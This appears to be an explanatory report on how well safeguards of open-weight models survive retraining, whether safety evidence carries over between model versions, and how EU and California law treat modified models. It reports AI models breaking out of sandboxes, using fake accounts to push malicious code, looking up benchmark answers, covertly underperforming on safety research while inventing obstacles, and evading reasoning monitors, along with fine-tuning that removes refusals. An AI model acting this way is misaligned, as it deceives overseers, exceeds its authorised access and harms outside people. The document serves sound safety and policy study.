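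Early tests made these safeguards look strong. Later in 2024, Qi and others retested several of them and found that an evaluation can easily overstate a safeguard's durability, partly because the outcome may change with details as minor as the order of the training examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, including two follow-up studies in which TAR resisted retraining poorly and also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Across the methods then available, several hundred training steps (individual adjustments of the weights) or fewer were consistently enough to undo the protection.

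A short test can miss such weaknesses. A hypothetical safeguard with a 95% chance of surviving each independent attempt would survive 30 attempts only about 21% of the time. A developer that tried only two or three would probably see no failures and might think the safeguard reliable.

The situation has not changed fundamentally since then. In December 2026, UK AISI still said that people can remove the safeguards from released models, referring to such models in general.

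### Never teaching the skill

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would resist retraining better if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged in the first stage, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

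The team tested the models' dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for it but are not themselves dangerous. The filtered models did much worse on these questions, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pre-training withstood in the same study.

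This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training text. By a standard estimate, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or roughly nine hours on a single H100 chip. A determined group could afford far more, though it might find collecting enough relevant text harder than paying for the computing. The experiment therefore shows that filtering greatly increases the text and computing needed to add the skill, but not that it puts the skill out of reach.

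Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information at the time of use, because a filtered model could answer from a passage it had never seen in training. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two safeguards complemented each other. But none of the defences the team tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. Larger models may be more exposed because they can take in more text at once. K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens, enough for several long textbooks.

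The models in this experiment were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped scaling up training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with a quarter by guessing. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

### Skills that grow out of harmless data

O'Brien and colleagues had more success with biology than Moonshot did with hacking, probably for two reasons. They filtered the data before training began, while Moonshot started with a model that already had some hacking skill. Much dangerous biology also consists of particular facts, which a filter can find, while writing an exploit mostly takes good programming. Neither team varied the timing and the subject separately, so their results don't show which mattered more.

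OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gives another reason to doubt partial filtering. The company filtered out hazardous text and used only about half as much of several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had learned from the full amount. Once the researchers had trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half the biology texts can still learn most of the facts in the other half.

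Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial example in which a model learns something harmful from harmless text. They invented a set of drugs and effects and wrote training text about them. They counted text as harmless if it told a patient which side effects a drug could have, and as harmful if it started with an injury and named a drug to cause it.

The researchers trained a small model on data from which they had removed all the harmful text. It learned to refuse plain requests for ways to hurt someone. But when they wrote the start of its reply, it gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and after fine-tuning on harmless data it did so 43.2% of the time. The model had never read those answers, so it must have worked them out by reversing what it knew about side effects.

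Removing every mention of dangerous side effects as well brought both rates close to zero, but it lowered the model's accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Real medicine is far more complicated than this invented world, so the exact rates are a poor guide to real models. But the same difficulty should arise wherever harmless and harmful uses rely on the same facts.

### Safety training during pre-training

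In their own method, Li and colleagues kept the side effects in the training text and trained the model to check itself. They divided the text into passages of about 100 words and, after each one, inserted a separate classifier's short verdict on whether it was safe. An unsafe verdict ended the document, so that the model would learn to stop when its own writing became unsafe.

In the invented world, this cut harmful answers to 7.6% when the researchers wrote the start of the reply and to 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Accuracy on legitimate questions was 75.0%. The team also trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real educational text. It was harder to trick than either a conventionally trained model or SafeLM, whose makers had rewritten unsafe web pages.

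However, Li and colleagues assumed that attackers could reach the model only through its developer's service, where they could send requests and buy fine-tuning. People who have the weights can train the model for longer and have more ways to interfere with its verdicts. The results are promising for closed models but do not yet show that the method would protect an open one.

Like filtering, the method is applied during pre-training. It leaves the dangerous knowledge in place and changes what the model tends to do with it, which makes it a form of alignment. Filtering instead tries to limit what the model is able to do. In 2026 some researchers proposed treating this aim, capability control, as a goal separate from alignment.

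Refusals should be distinguished from capability control. A refusal depends on the model judging a request correctly, but a model that lacks a skill can't use it whatever the user says. Capability control can also reduce both misuse and misaligned action. Constantin reports that K3 got out of a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model with weaker hacking skills would be less able to do that, whether or not anyone asked it to.

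Capability control is harder to lift for trusted users than refusals are. A developer can switch off refusals for vetted customers, as OpenAI does for security researchers, but giving them a skill the model never learned requires further training. With an open-weight model, the defenders Moonshot hopes to help also go without the skill.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

None of these methods guarantees that derivatives of an open model will stay limited. A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and ask how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b by privately training deliberately dangerous versions of it.

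Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with a good technical setup, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. This attacker could train an existing model much further but could not build an equally good one from scratch. OpenAI's staff acted as the attacker, using the company's own best training methods. Besides the versions for biology and hacking, they trained one only to stop refusing requests.

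The version trained to stop refusing declined almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The released model's scores could be misleading. It scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology did better than human experts. The biology version did worse than the experts on other tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

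OpenAI compared these versions with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" level of danger. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the worst-case version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The version trained for hacking also did worse than o3.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological skills of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. In SecureBio's tests, the worst-case version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI had not given the rival models extra training, which might have raised their scores and narrowed the difference. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might increase the biological danger a little but would not increase it substantially.

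The comparison with other open models would be a poor rule by itself, because small increases in skill add up across releases, as small relaxations of refusals do. OpenAI's "High" level stays fixed when a rival releases a new model, so it can stop this accumulation.

Under such a rule, Moonshot might have had to keep K3.1 Pro's weights private. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored 95% on Artificial Analysis's version of CyberGym, compared with 93% for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue service. OpenAI had launched that service with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rates "High" for cybersecurity. One test is not enough to determine a rating, but K3.1 Pro reached this score without anyone trying to make it more dangerous.

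### When training methods improve

OpenAI's test gives reasonable assurance against the kind of attacker its staff imagined, but it gives less against a state that can spend far more or an attacker with better methods. Wallace and colleagues expected further training to bring only targeted gains, because gpt-oss-120b had already had extensive training of the same kind. They left out AI self-improvement because they judged the model far from "High" capability in that area and unlikely to get much closer through fine-tuning.

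Like GLM-5.2, K3 shows how much further training can add without a new base model. Within about three months, before the cuts, Moonshot had raised K3's score on the company's own exploit test by 57 points. Few outsiders could match Moonshot's computing power, and a model with nearly three trillion weights is expensive to retrain. But K3's weights were already public, so Moonshot's later filtering does not prevent a well-resourced group from training K3 in its own way. Such a group could also try to teach K3.1 Pro the security tasks that Moonshot left out. Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as released and does not measure how quickly such training would restore the lost points.

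A developer can allow for better methods by releasing a model only if its worst-case version falls well short of the danger level. Nobody knows how wide that margin should be, and a jump as large as K3's would exceed most margins a developer might choose. The developer can repeat the worst-case test as methods improve, but it can't withdraw an open model's weights after a bad result. It can still warn defenders about what people could turn existing copies into.

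## Whether test results carry over from one model version to the next

Developers replace their models every few months, and customers and third parties modify them in between. Each time, someone has to decide how much of the evidence about the old version still applies to the new one.

### The parts of an assurance claim

An assurance claim specifies a model, a use, a set of dangers and a body of evidence. Anthropic (2025) published an unusually complete one for Claude Opus 4 in its Summer 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. The claim mainly covered use inside Anthropic or a major government, where the model could do the most damage. The danger was sabotage, defined as the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe, and the claim excluded harm in which people's bad intentions play a central part. The evidence came from tests, audits, monitoring and experience with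 similar models, mostly up to August 2025. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic gave several reasons for its claim about Opus 4. The model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or what it had done, and Anthropic thought it unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. The company also relied on the model's similarity to earlier ones and on partial monitoring, and warned that substantially weakening any of these factors could greatly increase the risk. It set conditions for extending the claim to later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

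Different changes break different parts of such a claim.

| Change | What no longer matches the claim | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, from further training, merging or distillation | The model, and with it most evidence about how the model behaves | Tests of outer filters, if the filters stay in place |
| Removed filters | The use, and any evidence that testers gathered with the filters on | Tests of the model alone |
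| New tools, such as internet access | The use, and often the dangers, because the model can now cause harm it could not cause before | Tests of what the model knows |
| New users | The use, and the mix of requests in the tests | Results for each kind of request, taken separately |

Several of these changes can happen together. In 2026 AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer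 to approve malicious code.

At launch, Anthropic had found the model's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. That finding may have been accurate for the settings Anthropic tested, but it gave little warning of what the model would do when given a hacking task and a live connection.

A claim can also be wrong about the setting from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to it.

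Whether the setting or the model was at fault matters for later versions, because a tendency in the weights may pass to the next model, while a faulty connection is no longer a problem once somebody fixes it. According to a list of criticisms summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents came from the configuration error and not from misaligned goals, but later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and the models themselves, citing their motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

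A risk assessment also needs to state exactly which dangers it covers. Three days after publishing its April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that some passages covered only alignment failures like those it had found in that model, rather than all future alignment risks.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

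A 1% limit on the failure rate is weak protection for a popular model, since it allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. The tests also have to be independent, so rewordings of one request count for much less than different requests.

The limit applies only to the mix of requests used in the tests. Suppose a hypothetical model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of hostile ones. If 1% of requests are hostile, its overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.3%, and it would pass all 300 tests drawn from that mix about 41% of the time. If the developer then opens the model to new users and 30% of requests are hostile, the failure rate rises to about 6%, even though the weights have not changed.

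A few hundred tests can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic found its first three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer running 300 such tests would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing none. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the rate was 21%. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but neither rate would have helped predict the other.

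### How far a derivative can differ from its original

Statisticians measure the gap between two sources of random outputs by the total variation distance. It is the largest difference, over all possible events, between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. If the original model produces output x with probability P(x) and the derivative produces it with probability Q(x), the distance is

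d = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where A can be any set of outputs, such as all replies that leak a password.

For example, an AI agent that reaches a locked file might stop, ask for permission or break in. If the original does these 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the derivative 85%, 9% and 6%, the distance between them is half the sum of the differences (5 + 0 + 5), or 5 points. The probability of any event can differ between the two models by at most this distance, and here the break-in rate differs by the full 5 points. So if tests show that the original fails less than 1% of the time, and the derivative is within 5 points of it on the same requests, the derivative fails less than 6% of the time. If nobody knows the distance, tests of the original put no limit on the derivative's failure rate.

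Small differences between two models can add up when they work as agents over many steps. Suppose that at every step, given the same history, the probability of any set of choices differs between the models by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the models were run side by side and coupled so that they chose alike as often as possible, the chance of their first differing at any given step would be at most 0.1%. The chance that they had made all the same choices after 1,000 steps would be at least 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The probability of any event over the whole job can therefore differ between the models by up to about 63 percentage points.

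That is a worst case, because two agents that choose differently at one step may still finish the same job in much the same way. But an example is easy to construct. If the original never deletes files without permission and the derivative has a 0.1% chance of doing so at each step, the derivative will do it in 63% of 1,000-step jobs, even though a comparison of single replies would hardly show the difference.

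Similar behavior on ordinary requests is also weak evidence of similar behavior on rare dangerous ones. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, two models could behave in opposite ways on every dangerous request and add only 0.01 points to the average distance between them. A developer could measure that average very precisely and still not know how the models compare on dangerous requests. The emergent misalignment in GPT-4o was hard to find for a similar reason, because it appeared on questions far removed from the fine-tuning data.

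### Successive versions of Claude and GPT

Published comparisons of successive models show large changes in both directions.

| What testers measured | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Share of cases in which the model went beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
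| Graded items completed in safety research and in matched capabilities research | GPT-5.6 Sol: almost no gap | GPT-6 Astra: about 10% and 16% |

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the results of a sandbox test that Anthropic ran in an isolated environment it had deliberately weakened. The rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by about 36 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two models' behavior in these scenarios is at least that large. Applying either model's result to the other would have been badly wrong, even though they share a name.

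Astra is better than the other GPT model in one respect and worse in another. OpenAI designed the test of authorised targets after the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its scope. Astra's perfect score is good evidence that OpenAI reduced this failure. But in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed over a third fewer of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research.

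OpenAI links the drop to the model's ethical doubts and thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The hidden poor performance is worrying because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A tester who knew that Sol had almost no gap would have had little reason to check Astra for one.

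OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning when instructed to do so. Assurances based on Sol's good behaviour might therefore carry over to Astra better than those based on OpenAI's ability to catch bad behaviour.

Smaller updates can also improve some behaviors and worsen others. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. It refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably, but also refused more harmless ones. It became slightly easier to mislead with harmful instructions from the operator, or when somebody else had written the start of its reply. An average over all the measures would have hidden these losses.

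A more capable model can be worse at a dangerous skill. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, models had to finish an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Opus 4 was far easier to catch than the older Sonnet 3.7 because it could not avoid mentioning the secret task in its written reasoning.

Models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes improvements hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they suspected a test. If suspicion explains much of the change, the better behavior may not carry over from the test to real work, even for the same model.

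### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to "low" in August because of the hacking incidents. The August rating covered models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal successor called Model 2.

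As part of its argument, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, widespread and undetected misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The report also acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would weaken that inference.

In October, METR, a research group that tests advanced models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic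 had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its evidence independently. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

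Limited capability is a sound reason for reassurance, but it stops applying as models improve. A plan to sabotage a company might need many steps, each of which must succeed unnoticed. If a model has an independent probability r of succeeding at each step, it completes all k steps with probability r^k. The table uses invented figures.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
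|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a model's success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing a 20-step plan becomes about thirty times higher. A test of short tasks could therefore show modest progress while the protection that unreliability gives against long harmful plans largely disappears. That protection was never as strong against harm from a single action, as Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report.

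The limits on what models can do have already moved a long way. In 2025, Anthropic described Opus 4 as unreliable on jobs longer than tens of minutes. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The two assessments use different standards, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, but the second limit would allow a model to do far more harm on its own.

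It may also be hard to tell when a model has become too capable for its weakness to be reassuring. METR gave Mythos 5 a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR's conclusion relied partly on the general trend and on a small amount of additional information from Anthropic. By November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

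Anthropic's assessments of automated research had the same problem. In February, Anthropic's models had reached the top of its capability tests, and its case that the risk was very low rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

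In its October 2025 review of the Opus 4 report, METR (2025) thought that the model could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without the tests making this obvious. But METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Both reasons weaken as models become more capable and less like earlier ones.

### Whether developers can learn from each version

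Frequent new versions also give developers more chances to find and correct mistakes. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, says developers can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left AI safety work because he thinks current strategies will be enough, argues that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and still be all right. He assumes no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since training is expensive and progress has been smooth.

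Some argue that when old test results don't carry over to a new model, it is often good news, because developers have fixed something. The record of 2026 partly supports them. Anthropic learned of the hacking incidents, changed its practices in August, and by November had a Mythos model that used out-of-bounds files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39%. OpenAI built a new test based on the Hugging Face break-in, and its next flagship model passed.

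Developers can learn only from failures they notice, though, and noticing them can take a long time. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company found it only in August, after releasing Mythos 5, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The later search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other case of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about the number of missed incidents, but this one still went unnoticed for about seven months.

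Leike adds that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models are not yet truly superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods will work for it. Developers can learn from a mistake only if they notice it and survive it, and both become less certain as models grow more capable.

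The reply also applies mainly to a developer's own line of models, since the developer will usually learn nothing from failures in derivatives that other people build.

### When old evidence can count for a new version

Testing every version from scratch would be wasteful, and evaluators don't do it. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member, and on what it already knew about earlier models and trends. It also ran a few tests of its own, with ten working days of access to the model. This was reasonable for a preliminary assessment of research skills, but it depended heavily on the developer's information being accurate and complete.

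One reason to apply a model's test results to its next version is that the two share much of their training. Versions with the same base model, similar data and similar post-training are more likely to have the same strengths and faults, but they may still differ. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 shared a base model, and post-training alone more than doubled the score for building exploits. A developer that relies on shared training should say which training stages were the same and test the abilities that the new stages were meant to improve.

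A measured limit on the change is stronger evidence, and it is easiest to obtain for compression or a light edit, where the developer has both models and can compare their probabilities directly. The measure D from the distillation experiments gives a limit on the total variation distance through a standard result called Pinsker's inequality:

d ≤ √(D/2)

In the earlier example of a student that learned to refuse, D fell to about 0.02, so the student and teacher could differ by at most 10 points on any event. They actually differed by 5. D adds up over the words of an answer, so an average of 0.0001 per word becomes 0.05 over 500 words, which allows a difference of up to 16 points. To get a useful limit for long answers, a developer needs the two models to be extremely close at every word. The limit covers only the prompts in the comparison, so the developer has to include dangerous requests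 and long agent tasks.

When only the filters or tools change, as between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, test results for the model alone can carry over. The developer still has to test the new system, because a tool can make a harmless tendency harmful.

Retesting on a fixed schedule is not enough by itself. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, but Mythos 5.1 arrived less than seven weeks after the cut-off for the August report. Tse and colleagues propose repeating the affected tests after any material change, which would cover models that arrive between reports. A developer could also commit in advance to retest when it removes a filter, when a capability score passes the level assumed in the original claim, after an incident, and when a new training method could draw out hidden skills.

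The size of a retest can depend on what prompted it. Thirty independent sandbox scenarios would almost certainly reveal at least one violation in a version with Mythos 5's 39% violation rate, since the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million. A version with a 3% rate would pass all thirty about 40% of the time. A developer would need more than 100,000 scenarios for each model to distinguish reliably between rates of 3.3% and 3.1%. A short test at every release can therefore catch large increases, but ruling out small increases or very rare failures takes far more evidence about the new version itself.

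## How the EU and California treat modified models

A modified model may need new tests, but the person who modified it often has no legal duty to run them. The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work, on the provider. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who changes another company's model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of these parts of the Act on them.

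### The one-third test

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as an indicator of such a change. The modifier counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

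If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25. A fine-tune of 10^21 operations is one ten-thousandth of that, so the person who ran it would normally have none of a provider's duties. The fine-tune could still change what the model refuses, as fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples did with Llama 3.1.

For real models, too, reaching the threshold takes far more computing than removing safety training. A modifier of gpt-oss-120b would need about 700,000 hours on H100 chips to reach it, while undoing Llama 2's safety training took less than $200 of computing.

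If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. For the largest models, this threshold is much lower than a third of the original's compute. Someone who modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations can use 10^26 before becoming a provider if they know the original figure, but only about 3.3 × 10^24, thirty times less, if they don't know it and can't estimate it.

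A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that these duties cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

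The original provider may keep some responsibility for smaller changes. One of the Commission's reasons for the threshold is that the original provider of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how a modification that large would change the risk. This suggests, although the Commission does not state this as a rule, that the provider can foresee at least some smaller changes, such as the removal of refusals, and should consider them in its own risk assessment.

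Who counts as the modifier is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service. The Commission decides case by case and treats control of the weights as an important factor, and the developer usually has that control. A company can also become a provider without training anything. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a firm that builds the model into a product for EU customers is responsible for the model instead.

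### What compute misses

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and chose it largely for convenience. Developers can estimate it fairly easily, and it roughly tracks the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. A relative threshold treats large and small models alike, since training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. The high threshold also exempts the many businesses that adapt a model to their own work. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach it and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

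But compute measures how much training took place, not what the model learned. A company that used 40% of the original's compute to improve a model's Finnish would become a provider, while someone who removed all its refusals in an afternoon would not. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach dangerous biology to models trained on filtered data, and would have needed about 600 times more text than they used to reach a third of the original training compute. Editing weights directly or merging models takes hardly any compute.

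Several people who modify a model in turn could also each stay below the threshold while exceeding it in total. If five people each retrained the previous person's version with 10% of the compute used to train the original, they would use half of that compute in total. None of them would become a provider unless the Commission counted their changes together.

EU law already has an effects-based test for changes to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A similar test for models could be whether a modified version still refuses what the original refused. It would cover copies deliberately altered to weaken refusals, but also businesses whose ordinary fine-tuning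 had weakened them by accident. Those businesses would also have to pay for safety tests, although the harm from accidentally weakened refusals may be just as real.

The Commission could move towards such a test without new legislation, because its threshold is only indicative and what matters is whether a change is significant. Its FAQ is stricter, and describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the duties for general-purpose models still apply, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI practices involving non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, regardless of how much compute anyone used.

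The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. Everything a developer does to its own model after the main pre-training run begins counts as work on the same model, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final guidelines made this explicit. GLM-5.3 would presumably count as the same model as GLM-5.2, despite being much better at building exploits, so two versions can be the same model under the guidelines without being equally safe. The provider of a model with systemic risk must still keep assessing it throughout its life, so it can't rely on old results.

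### SB 1047 and SB 53

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have made original developers responsible for many derivatives of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to its text, the bill applied to "covered models", which cost more than $100 million to train. The law firm Pillsbury says "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies as well as copies that were fine-tuned, changed in other ways after training or combined with other software.

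Under California's proposed SB 1047, a fine-tuned version would become a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million (JD Supra, *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*). An earlier draft had set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's compute and required developers to give modifiers enough information to check whether they had reached it (thezvi, *SB 1047 Is Weakened*).

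If the original model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the EU's threshold is 4 × 10^25, close to the 3 × 10^25 in California's SB 1047. If the original was trained with ten times as many operations, the EU's threshold rises to 4 × 10^26, while California's would have stayed the same.

The larger difference was that SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for changes below the threshold. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the developer's safety plan had to address post-training modifications and the potential risks of derivatives. A first violation that led to harm could cost the developer 10% of what it had spent on training compute, and later violations could cost 30%. Under the July 2024 draft, a developer also could not release a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

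The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives of a model in their own custody or control, not those running on other people's computers.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mostly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and modifications (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). Developers' main duties are to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new or substantially modified model available to third parties, send risk assessments to the state and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). Unlike SB 1047, the law has no category for derivatives, so it does not make the original developer responsible for copies that others alter.

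| Situation | EU AI Act, under the 2025 guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer retrains its own model | Its duties continue; the model counts as the same one | The developer answers for it | The developer reports on it if the change is substantial |
| Someone else fine-tunes it lightly | The modifier normally has no provider duties | The original developer's safety plan must cover the risk | No specific duty for the original developer |
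| Someone else retrains it on a very large scale | The modifier becomes a provider above a third of the original's compute | The modifier becomes a developer above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | The modifier may become a frontier developer above 10^26 operations |

### Whether developers should answer for strangers' changes

The main objection to SB 1047's approach is that a developer cannot control what strangers do to a downloaded model, and may never learn of it. A stranger might train it on dangerous data, combine it with tools that did not exist at its release, or use a training method invented years later. A developer that risked heavy fines for these changes might stop publishing weights, which would hurt defenders who need to run a model on their own machines.

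Supporters reply that developers choose to publish weights, which makes every later change possible, and that they know the model better than anyone else when they make that choice. Someone also has to consider the risk, and there are far fewer original developers than modifiers. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, which defends the bill, points out that most open models are derivatives and would have faced no requirements. If someone started from Meta's largest Llama 3 model, safety would have been Meta's concern.

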